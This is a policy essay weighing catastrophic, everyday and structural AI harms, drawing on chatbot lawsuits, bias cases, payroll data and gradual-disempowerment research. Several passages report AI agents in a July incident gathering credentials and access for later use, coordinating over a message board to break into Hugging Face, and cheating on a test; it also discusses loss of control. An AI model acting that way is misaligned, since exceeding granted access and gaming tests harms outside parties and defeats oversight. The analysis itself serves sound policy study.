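Nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is. Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton, are on opposite sides of this debate (Daou, 2026, *Safety vs Innovation?*). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the idea that AI could escape control and destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative.

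Supporters can reply that the case for a law against frontier threats does not depend on a risk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues show that both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, so people extend their doubts about human extinction to much smaller disasters. Anthropic's draft bill, for instance, sets its threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries. A lawmaker who finds the idea of extinction absurd may still want a rule about cyberattacks that shut down hospitals, and debate about cyberattacks can now draw on measurements.

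The reply is weaker for AI that permanently escapes control. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, published in February 2026, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the July incident has since added to the evidence. Some agents collected credentials and access because these might be useful later, as the theory about acquiring resources predicts. But they did it to cheat on a test, which is far short of successfully resisting their makers.

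Another objection concerns the word "rogue". Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that people who think of risk as something inside a model overlook the humans who chose how to build and test it. OpenAI's own account supports this. The company ran the tests with reduced safeguards, and one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know this, so they restarted the tests. These decisions were outside the scope of the independent investigation.

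A frontier law can answer this objection if it is drafted well, because it puts duties on companies rather than models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026, cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason to act. But it requires companies to report an event only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. On a plain reading, OpenAI would not have had to report the incident the bill cites. METR's proposal answers the objection better. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the serious ones, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

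Critics also say that developers benefit from a category that only they can measure. Mistral, a French company that releases open-weight models, told Axios that there is a risk in letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. Mistral has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point is valid regardless. Swoboda and colleagues answer a related charge, that technology executives talk about extinction to attract investment and dominate policy. They find no evidence that such talk caused the investment, and note that academics and politicians also signed the 2023 statement. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.

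Their answer leaves open who can measure the danger. The December test shows that a government body can, and Irregular's work shows that a private evaluator can. But both needed a model that OpenAI chose to provide, and the July investigators worked within dates that OpenAI had set. The objection is therefore a good reason to give outside testers a legal right of access rather than to leave the threats unmeasured.

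### Disagreements among supporters

People who agree that frontier threats are dangerous are divided over whether the companies that warn of them should help write the rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates were among its harshest critics. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than under current law.

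Anthropic has long held that a leading developer is included in policy discussions in Washington and can use that position to argue for strong rules. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement defending the bill by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the company's ideas would look like as a bill, and he promised changes. Mowshowitz, who also worries about catastrophe, replied that small corrections would not fix the bill's central problem. Bengio takes a harder line on the companies in general, and Transformer headlined an October interview with him "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

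Hashim's criticism contains some evidence for the other side, because he credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. Developers know these subjects firsthand, which is a good reason for legislators to ask them how the systems fail, but not a reason to let them decide how many deaths a court must foresee before it can act.

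Supporters also differ over which catastrophes belong in the category. Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists destructive chaos caused by weak actors, loss of control, and the concentration of power among strong actors. Concentrated power is a structural harm that can also be a catastrophe, and a narrow law could make it worse if its rules for dangerous models are so demanding that only two or three companies can meet them. Fewer people would be able to build a weapon, but those companies would have more power over everyone else.

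## The case for putting everyday harms first

People who would put everyday harms first argue that a government with limited time should deal with injuries that have already happened before it deals with forecasts. Most frontier threats are still forecasts, and the break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage. With everyday harms, many of the victims can be identified, and investigators can often work out what went wrong. The remedies are familiar: a right to appeal against a computer's decision, a test for bias before a system goes into use, and compensation from the company responsible. The injuries also tend to fall on people with little power to object, such as criminal defendants, disabled people who depend on the state for care, and children.

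The case for putting everyday harms first depends on those harms recurring, because a law can only prevent future injuries. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a CSET study, found at least eleven incidents in the AI Incident Database in which faulty facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest. This record gives policymakers reason to expect more such arrests without relying on a theory of AI. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, add that existing harms can build up into larger ones, such as damage to democracy. They accept that long-term planning requires some work on existential risks, but they want policymakers to set priorities according to how often a harm occurs and who suffers it.

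### Who makes the argument

Supporters agree that everyday harms should come first but emphasise different ones. Civil-rights organisations, such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, focus on discrimination in hiring, policing and public benefits. Parents' groups and lawyers for bereaved families focus on harm to children from chatbots. Unions focus on software used to hire, schedule, monitor and dismiss workers.

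A remedy that satisfies one of these groups may do nothing for another. An audit could show that a scheduling program treats workers of every race alike, but they would all still get their shifts at short notice. Age checks could keep children away from a chatbot, but they usually require the company to collect more personal data, which privacy advocates dislike.

Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, was worried when politicians began to call every concern about AI a safety issue. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023), he feared that campaigners for workers and civil rights would end up with audits and reporting rules, while the surveillance and loss of worker power that make AI profitable continued. His evidence is an analogy with the 1940s, when the Truman administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence". On the account Chen follows,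 the reforms modernized the police without limiting what they could lawfully do. The analogy can't establish what AI audits will achieve, but it does explain why some people who care most about present harms distrust a broad safety law even when it mentions those harms.

### The chatbot lawsuits

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or make their own. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then sued, claiming that its chatbots had shown their children sexual content or encouraged self-harm or violence. According to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the company added pop-ups pointing to mental health resources, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations, and early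 in 2026 agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. The lawsuits therefore changed the product, but the settlement did not establish whether a chatbot was responsible for Sewell Setzer's death, and no court decided the question.

Character.AI, once worth $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted by CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and says the company also blamed high development costs. The bankruptcy therefore can't be attributed to lawsuits by grieving families alone.

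Character.ai named its buyers on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs offered more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists 7 and 8 December for the court hearing on both sales. The platform sale includes adult users' chat histories but, the company says, not the accounts or data of under-18s. The standard contract offered to bidders included none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set on the sale of user data, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

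This outcome makes compensation look less dependable than the argument assumes. A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, and anyone with an unsettled claim has to wait alongside its other creditors. Supporters of a separate frontier category say that liability fails when a company cannot pay for the damage, but a company, especially a small one, can reach that point without causing a catastrophe.

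Florida sued OpenAI, a much richer defendant, on 1 June 2026, becoming the first state to do so. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint with ten counts, including negligence and deceptive trade practices, that seeks up to $10,000 per violation. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the complaint cites the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University.

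Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists examples from the complaints, including help with suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and bad tax advice. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed four private suits on the same day, after a dozen earlier ones.

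The eight states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the number of states is weaker evidence than eight separate investigations would be. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), but the concern is bipartisan. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties signed a warning to a dozen AI companies about chatbots and children (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025).

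The complaints may also describe a product that has since changed. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations, and all the states' examples may predate it. The watchdog Common Sense Media tested the new version and found that some of the protections did not work as intended.

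The states are suing over deception, which partly avoids the difficulty of proving what caused a death. They generally have to show that the company misled consumers, and they can try to do so with the company's own statements and internal warnings.

### Biased decisions and sexual deepfakes

The record of biased and mistaken decisions goes back much further than the recent chatbot cases. The clearest example in Hoffmann's study comes from Arkansas, where a state programme used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care each disabled person should get. Many people lost hours although their health had not changed. When they complained, neither the state agency nor the software vendor found anything wrong. A lawsuit finally forced an inspection, which showed that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and had made incorrect calculations for more than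 19% of the people in the scheme. The case fits the argument closely because the victims were known, the cause was a specific error, and the people affected had to go to court to get anyone to look for it.

The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. Judges consulted its scores when they set bail and sentences. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores given to more than 18,000 people and found that the program wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Hoffmann concludes that COMPAS probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions. Its maker disputed ProPublica's analysis, saying that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Researchers later proved that if two groups have different recorded rates of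 reoffending, an imperfect score cannot meet both standards of fairness at once. The harm had already happened, but it was harder to remedy because people first had to agree on what would count as fair.

Human review, which Hoffmann recommends for contested decisions, can fail too. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to catch people who had paid someone else to sit an English test for immigrants to Britain. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, a rate so high that anyone should have realised it was broken. ETS declared a flagged test invalid only if two members of staff agreed, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government cancelled thousands of visas as a result.

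Sexual deepfakes raise a different difficulty because the harm is intentional. Hoffmann found dozens of incidents in which people used AI to make intimate images of others without their consent, and the victims were overwhelmingly women and girls. Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents involving generative AI and found that malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents. When malicious use led to psychological harm, it usually involved pornography made without the victim's knowledge. In those cases, every tool the researchers could identify was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. A government can and probably should ban "nudify" apps, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

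Most of the incidents in Li and colleagues' study harmed people who had never used the system, which supports the claim that the burden falls on those with little say. But they also discuss an analysis by Velázquez and others of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI, where most of the harm fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easy to produce a fake of someone else. They also assumed the worst case where a report left the outcome unclear, which weakens their figures. Neither analysis measured how poor or powerless the victims were. The argument that everyday harms fall on such people relies on individual cases like the Arkansas one, and in the chatbot lawsuits the victim is usually the user.

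### CSET's six mechanisms

Hoffmann reviewed more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database that CSET's researchers had annotated, and identified six mechanisms by which the harms came about. Because those incidents were not a random sample, she then tested the list on a random sample of 200 incidents.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example | Measure that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | "Nudify" apps | Ban the use |
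| Misuse | A user does harm against the developer's wishes | State-backed hackers use ChatGPT for phishing | Restrict access or outputs |
| Attack on an AI system | An outsider exploits a weakness in the system | Prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards | Avoid relying on a single input |
| AI failure | The system makes errors or gives biased results | Arkansas care hours | Testing, and a way to contest decisions |
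| Failure of human oversight | The person in charge misses an error or cannot overrule it | British language test | Design the task around human limits |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the place where someone uses it | Starbucks shift scheduling | Consult the people affected beforehand |

AI failure was the most common mechanism in the random sample, with 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built one for the purpose.

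Integration harm is the least obvious of the six and the closest to what unions complain about. Starbucks used software to match shifts to the number of customers it expected. The software did so, but workers got schedules that kept changing, often at short notice, and their hours varied widely from week to week. Similarly, Chicago's gunshot detectors led to about 70 police dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers took longer to reach people who had called 911. Hoffmann suspects that the database undercounts such cases because bad work schedules rarely make the news.

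The study's most quoted conclusion is that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". If so, laws that identify dangerous systems by the computing power used to train them would miss most of the harm. The programs in Arkansas and at Starbucks each did one narrow job, and no computing threshold would have covered them.

There is little evidence for a correlation between capability and harm, weak or strong. Hoffmann gives examples but no statistic. Calculating one would require data on how capable each system was and how widely it was used, and incident reports seldom contain either. Simple programs have also been in use for longer and in more places, so they would account for many entries in an incident database even if each were fairly safe. Her examples do support a more modest claim she makes elsewhere in the study, that a system's tendency to do harm is "not always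 tied to its capabilities".

### Capability after 2026

Hoffmann's finding, published in October 2025, covered the record "to date". The following July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in August Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers from the company (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). A shift scheduler could not have done this, however careless people were with it. In the AI Security Institute's December test, the newer models broke in but the older one did not. Capability plainly matters a great deal for attacks on well-defended computers.

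The break-in also fits poorly into the six mechanisms. No user had misused the agents, and no outsider had attacked them. "AI failure" is the nearest match, but Hoffmann uses that term for errors, malfunctions, worsening performance and bias, whereas these agents were very good at something nobody had asked them to do.

The chatbot cases fit the finding better. Capability matters up to a point, because a chatbot must be able to hold a long and convincing conversation. But the states mostly blame design in their complaints: models that flatter users and imitate emotion, and safeguards that are easy to get around. Character.AI had about 70 employees in 2025 and competed with far larger companies, yet families accused both it and OpenAI of the same kinds of harm.

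The finding therefore still holds for everyday harms but is no longer a reliable guide to AI as a whole. It was always about the number of incidents, which counts a death and an embarrassing photograph equally unless someone also grades their severity. A lawmaker could accept everything in Hoffmann's study and still want a special rule for the few models that can break into a well-defended network.

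### Existing law, new dangers and the word "everyday"

Many of the harms cited in this argument are already illegal. Discrimination in hiring is against the law whether or not a computer does it, and so is lying to consumers. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit against OpenAI, makes the same point in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*: "No law has an AI exemption." If this objection is right, the states need to enforce the laws they have, and a new category of AI harm would add little.

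The Arkansas case is the best reply to this objection. The people who lost care hours could go to court, but the error went uncorrected until they did, because nobody had a duty to look for it. The consumer-protection suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making false promises of safety, so a company that promised nothing would be harder to sue, even though its chatbot might be just as dangerous. The objection still has some force. It suggests that money for investigators may do more good than another statute, and that new laws, such as those California passed in September 2026, should fill particular gaps.

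The word "everyday" is also a problem because it makes documented harms as serious as a teenager's suicide or a wrongful arrest sound minor. Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that the word describes where these harms come from, which is ordinary products and routine decisions, and not how bad they are. Li and colleagues prefer "existing risks", which avoids the problem.

A harder objection is that records of past harm cannot include unprecedented harms. At the end of 2025, no incident database would have led anyone to expect hundreds of AI agents to use a message board to organise an attack on another company. Hoffmann answers that good incident reporting helps governments notice new kinds of harm early. This works when the first case is small, as it was at Hugging Face, but not when it is an epidemic.

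A weaker form of the argument holds. When a harm keeps recurring and the fix is cheap, as with an untested benefits program, there is no good reason to make the victims wait while experts debate the odds of a catastrophe. But this does not mean that work on catastrophes should wait until those victims have been helped. The states suing OpenAI have not postponed concerns about catastrophe. Iowa's complaint has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents, and Idaho's lists "lost loved ones" and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in the same sentence.

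## The case for structural harms

The states suing OpenAI accuse it of wrongdoing, but people who worry most about structural harms expect AI's largest effects to come from behaviour that no court would condemn. For example, a firm automates a task because its rivals have done so, a government agency buys software to clear a backlog, and a student asks a chatbot because it is quicker than a library. Each decision is sensible, but millions of them together can take work, power or knowledge away from people who had no say in them.

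The process usually starts when AI makes one way of doing something cheaper or faster. Anyone who keeps to the old way falls behind, so more people switch. The old way then deteriorates as fewer people learn the skill, and going back becomes harder than refusing to switch would have been at the start.

Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, use bail decisions to show how a structural harm differs from an ordinary fault. They class racial bias that a bail algorithm learns from its training data as a capability risk. An interaction risk comes from how the system fits into the world around it. For example, judges who find the algorithm helpful may leave more and more of each decision to it, until the courts lose some of their authority. Better training data would reduce the bias but could speed up this handover by giving judges more reason to trust the algorithm.

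The way people use AI can also harm knowledge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people get much of their news and analysis through AI. As more of public life depends on these systems, it becomes harder for any one person to avoid them.

### Entry-level jobs in numbers

In an imaginary industry, 100 firms each hire ten beginners a year. A beginner costs $60,000 a year and does routine work worth $55,000, so the firm loses $5,000 a year, or $25,000 over five years of training. By then the beginner is an experienced worker, and whoever employs them saves $60,000 in recruitment costs. Half of these workers leave for rival firms, so the firm that trained them saves an average of only $30,000 per beginner. That is still $5,000 more than it lost on training, so it keeps hiring.

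Then someone sells software that does the same routine work for $50,000 a year. A beginner's work is now worth no more than that to the firm, so five years of training cost it $50,000, for the same expected saving of $30,000. The firm therefore saves money by hiring fewer beginners. The industry as a whole loses, because every trained worker saves some firm $60,000, more than the training costs. But no single firm can expect to collect enough of that saving to make training worthwhile.

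Suppose each firm keeps six of its ten trainee places, for work that software does badly. The industry now trains 600 people a year instead of 1,000. For five years nothing seems wrong, because earlier recruits are still finishing their training. After that, 600 workers finish training each year while 1,000 experienced workers retire. If the industry began with 20,000 experienced workers, it has 16,000 fifteen years after the cut, although no firm has dismissed anyone.

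The shortage might correct itself, but only after several years. Once an experienced worker saves a firm more than $100,000, training a recruit is worth the cost even if the firm has only a one-in-two chance of keeping them. But the shortage does not begin until the sixth year, and recruits hired then need five years to learn the job. By that time the software may be able to do the experienced workers' jobs too, which would end the firms' shortage without helping the workers.

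Expectations can speed up the decline. In what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, firms and individuals stop developing skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the takeover more likely. A student who avoids accountancy for this reason may be making a good choice and still add to the shortage of accountants. Beginners also lose learning that is harder to measure. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) points out that a beginner who proofreads other people's reports also learns how good ones are written.

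### What the payroll records show

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. After allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other work. Employment of experienced workers in the exposed occupations was stable, and employers had adjusted staff numbers more than pay. This looks like the early years of the imaginary industry, with fewer beginners but no shortage yet of experienced workers.

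The main rival explanation is that employers hired too many people after the pandemic and then stopped hiring. This could account for some of the decline, particularly in software, and probably explains much of the fall in New York City's entry-level vacancies for computer science graduates, which Wilkins (2026), in *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows*, attributes to AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they left out technology firms. They also found the losses concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than those where it helps people do it. Charts from their August 2026 update, reproduced in Karmi's *AI is hitting entry-level jobs hardest, Stanford study finds* (2026), show the same split. A general correction for over-hiring would not obviously spare the jobs where AI only assists, so the split is the best evidence that AI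 is part of the cause.

The records are weaker evidence of how much harm this has done, because young people who would once have become programmers may have found other work. *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports a similar fall of about 14% since 2022 in young workers' entry into the most exposed occupations, but no wave of layoffs.

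### Corporate power, labour and land

Two groups of writers with little else in common make the case for structural harms. One comes from political economy, the study of how power and markets shape each other. Its best-known representative in AI is the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies.

AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that people should ask whether OpenAI's power, which is tied to Microsoft's, is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. Building the largest models takes computing power, data and money that a few companies already control. Challengers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore depend on backing from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The big firms gain from the rush to build data centres even if the AI boom fails, because they own the infrastructure. Employers, police forces and benefits offices also use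 AI on people who cannot opt out, and software that schedules and monitors staff makes their work less secure.

Others in this tradition concentrate on public money, energy and land. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) criticises the American government for supporting the spread of data centres with subsidies and tax breaks. It calculates that federal policy let three companies avoid $50 billion in taxes in 2025. This figure measures lost revenue and does not account for what the public received in return.

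These writers are better at showing who has power than at showing what AI added to it. Microsoft and Google were dominant before ChatGPT existed, as AI Now itself stresses. Some of the harms can also be traced fairly easily to the people who made the decisions. For example, when a government gives a company a tax break, voters can hold somebody responsible.

### Gradual disempowerment and its relatives

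The other group comes from AI safety research, where the usual fear was a sudden seizure of power by AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route. They argue that economies and governments serve human interests as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but mostly because these institutions cannot run without people. Labour receives around 60% of American national income, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

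If AI does most of this work more cheaply, that dependence disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, a country whose government is funded by oil or similar income and so has less need to listen to its citizens. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate people or give them a vote. Competition would be enough to cause this, even if no AI system rebelled, because companies and countries that insisted on keeping people in charge would lose to those that did not.

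Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI and sharing out the money would move the problem, because citizens would depend on the state for their income when the state no longer depended on them. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs. Their argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people at nearly all mental work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move to others. If AI does the same, most of the later steps in the argument fail.

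*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses after an event it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to the way minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to a significant total.

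Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked media have destroyed trust, and surveillance is everywhere. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets collapse, people riot, and governments too distracted to cooperate drift into war. This is a thought experiment, and she gives no probability for it. The scenario includes plenty of deliberate misuse, so it is only partly structural by the definition used here. The structural part is the loss of resilience, which lets one attack do so much damage.

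Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar idea into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, the harms will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone, and the total will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Most of the work falls on the middle claim. Bales supports it by describing four ways in which some harms could leave society less able to deal with the rest:

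- Inequality and unemployment could cause unrest and weaken the state.
- A run of emergencies could use up money, staff and attention.
- Rich people could protect themselves and lose interest in a solution.
- Disinformation could stop people agreeing on what the problem is.

Two of his examples show how this might work. The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and at the height of the Covid pandemic the service had little spare capacity. A similar attack at that time would probably have done far more harm than the two emergencies did separately.

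Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, just as NASA studies how a mission might fail. He deliberately leaves out the ways AI could help, such as better defences against cyberattacks. His paper therefore gives a reason to investigate, but it cannot show that the danger outweighs the benefits.

### Where the two traditions part

Writers in both traditions hold that AI systems can do harm while working as intended, so testing models one at a time will miss part of the danger. They also fear concentrated power. Bales's first suggestion for reducing the risk is to work against that concentration, and AI Now would agree.

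AI Now and Kulveit and colleagues disagree about who is responsible. AI Now blames particular companies and executives, and believes the public can defeat them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it hardly matters who runs the companies, because competition would force out a chief executive who held back. They say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, although they propose taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI may own.

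The safety researchers' case depends much more on progress in AI than AI Now's does. If AI stopped improving, gradual disempowerment would become much less likely, but AI Now's argument would lose little. AI Now says that its objections stand whether or not the technology works well, and a bad hiring program can give an employer as much power over applicants as a good one.

They also disagree about where this leads. AI Now is concerned with inequality and insecurity that people already experience, while the safety researchers are concerned with permanent loss of human control. In November 2026 the AI Now Institute promoted an interview in which its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". Kasirzadeh thinks the two sides have less to argue about than they suppose, because the social harms one side studies could build up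 into the catastrophe the other fears. That would be a good reason to work together if the later steps in her scenario were better established.

### A map of systemic risks

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) reviews the academic literature on these risks. Three reviewers screened the titles and abstracts of 1,452 unique documents, and 86 papers remained at the end. The team used these papers to identify 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk, meaning things that cause or contribute to it.

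Uuk and colleagues' categories of systemic risk include the economy, power, democracy, information and the environment, which are familiar structural concerns. The categories also include warfare and loss of control, because they use "systemic risk" in its EU sense, which is wider than structural harm. Bankers use the term for the collapse of a whole financial system through linked failures. The paper's list of sources of risk is more useful for understanding how structural harm arises. It includes races between developers, dependence on a few providers, and "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models and so shares the same mistakes.

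Uuk and colleagues did not judge whether the risks were plausible. They based this first version of their taxonomy on a rapid reading of the papers, many of which had not been peer reviewed. The taxonomy is good evidence of which risks scholars discuss, but even a risk that 20 papers mention may not be real.

### No event, no defendant and no clear test

Two of the 50 sources are the difficulty of recognizing harm and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for it. Sceptics can use both as objections, because a government that cannot say what happened or who did it will struggle to write a law against it.

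A survey from the summer of 2026 shows how looking for events can miss structural harms. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that about 3% said yes, while about 9% said they had had a promotion or other advancement related to AI. The result is a useful check on talk of mass layoffs, but a graduate whom nobody hired has no job to lose and would truthfully answer no. The imaginary industry could lose a fifth of its experienced workers without anyone answering yes. Payroll records can show such a change where surveys and incident reports cannot, so a harm without an event is harder to notice but can still be measured.

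The lack of a defendant is mainly a problem for lawsuits. The 100 firms each cut four places, for a total loss of 400. Suing one firm would be unfair, and winning would restore 1% of the loss.

The complaint that nothing could prove the argument wrong is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues say that an economy could appear to thrive while people lost their influence over it, and in one of their charts wages rise before they collapse. Rising wages would then not count against the theory, even though falling wages would support it. They do propose measurements, such as AI's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much popular culture AI produces. These would help, but Kulveit and colleagues leave the critical thresholds to future research. They could make the theory easier to test by predicting, for instance, how far labour's share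 of income will have fallen by the time AI can do most office work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds a related weakness in both Kulveit and colleagues' account and Kasirzadeh's, which is that feedback only makes things worse. Societies slide towards disaster without effective opposition, although people have often organised against technologies they disliked, and governments have changed course. This criticism is mostly fair. Both accounts include resistance but give it little chance of working. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic pressure and AI policing to overcome it, and in Kasirzadeh's account governments respond to resistance against surveillance with more surveillance. By November 2026 AI Now was advertising a discussion of the midterm elections under the headline "Americans vote down data centers, AI and oligarchy". A campaign group's headline is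 weak evidence about why people voted, but it is at least a sign that the public has not accepted the process quietly.

If Jedlička is right, a smooth slide into disempowerment is less likely, but the future is still not safe. He expects serious social conflict, some of it caused by what people believe AI is about to do. His example of a belief that causes what it predicts is a run on a healthy bank. A rush of students away from threatened professions would work in much the same way.

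### Laws that act without a single incident

Several established areas of law deal with harms that build up from many causes, so there is precedent for treating structural harm from AI the same way.

Competition law is the closest match for AI Now's concerns. Regulators can block a merger before it harms anyone, based on its probable effect on a market. They can also take on an existing monopoly, and AI Now cites the American government's court victories over Google's dominance in search and advertising. But a monopoly case requires a defendant and proof of particular conduct. Competition law also can't address the loss of entry-level jobs when 100 rival firms separately decide to train fewer people, because the market is still competitive. Breaking up the largest AI companies might even speed up gradual disempowerment, since Kulveit and colleagues see competition as one of its main causes.

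Environmental law is a closer analogy to the entry-level case. A government can limit the total amount of a pollutant in the air without tracing one child's asthma to one exhaust pipe, because instruments measure the pollutant and medical research links its level to the amount of illness. Training places are also easy to count. In the imaginary industry, a payment of a little over $20,000 for each beginner would make training worthwhile again, and a levy on all 100 firms could fund it. Officials would not have to identify a culprit, but they would have to be fairly sure that the industry would still need experienced people in fifteen years.

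Kasirzadeh bases her proposal for monitoring accumulative risks on financial regulation. Regulators make banks hold capital against losses, even banks that have done nothing wrong, because one failure can spread to others. She proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor a sector and share what they found. The comparison supports her method, but bank regulators can learn which figures matter from a long history of crashes, while there is no record of a society handing its economy over to machines. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which turns Kulveit and colleagues' scenario into a flowchart, suggests that much of the work would have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's basic needs are met.

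These parallels answer the objections about events and defendants well. They help less with the missing test, because each kind of law relies on quantities that people can measure and have good reason to connect with harm. Lost training places meet that standard, or could soon, but human influence over society does not. The case for measuring that influence is therefore much stronger than the case for legally limiting how much of it people may hand to AI.

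## The case for existing law and a shorter list

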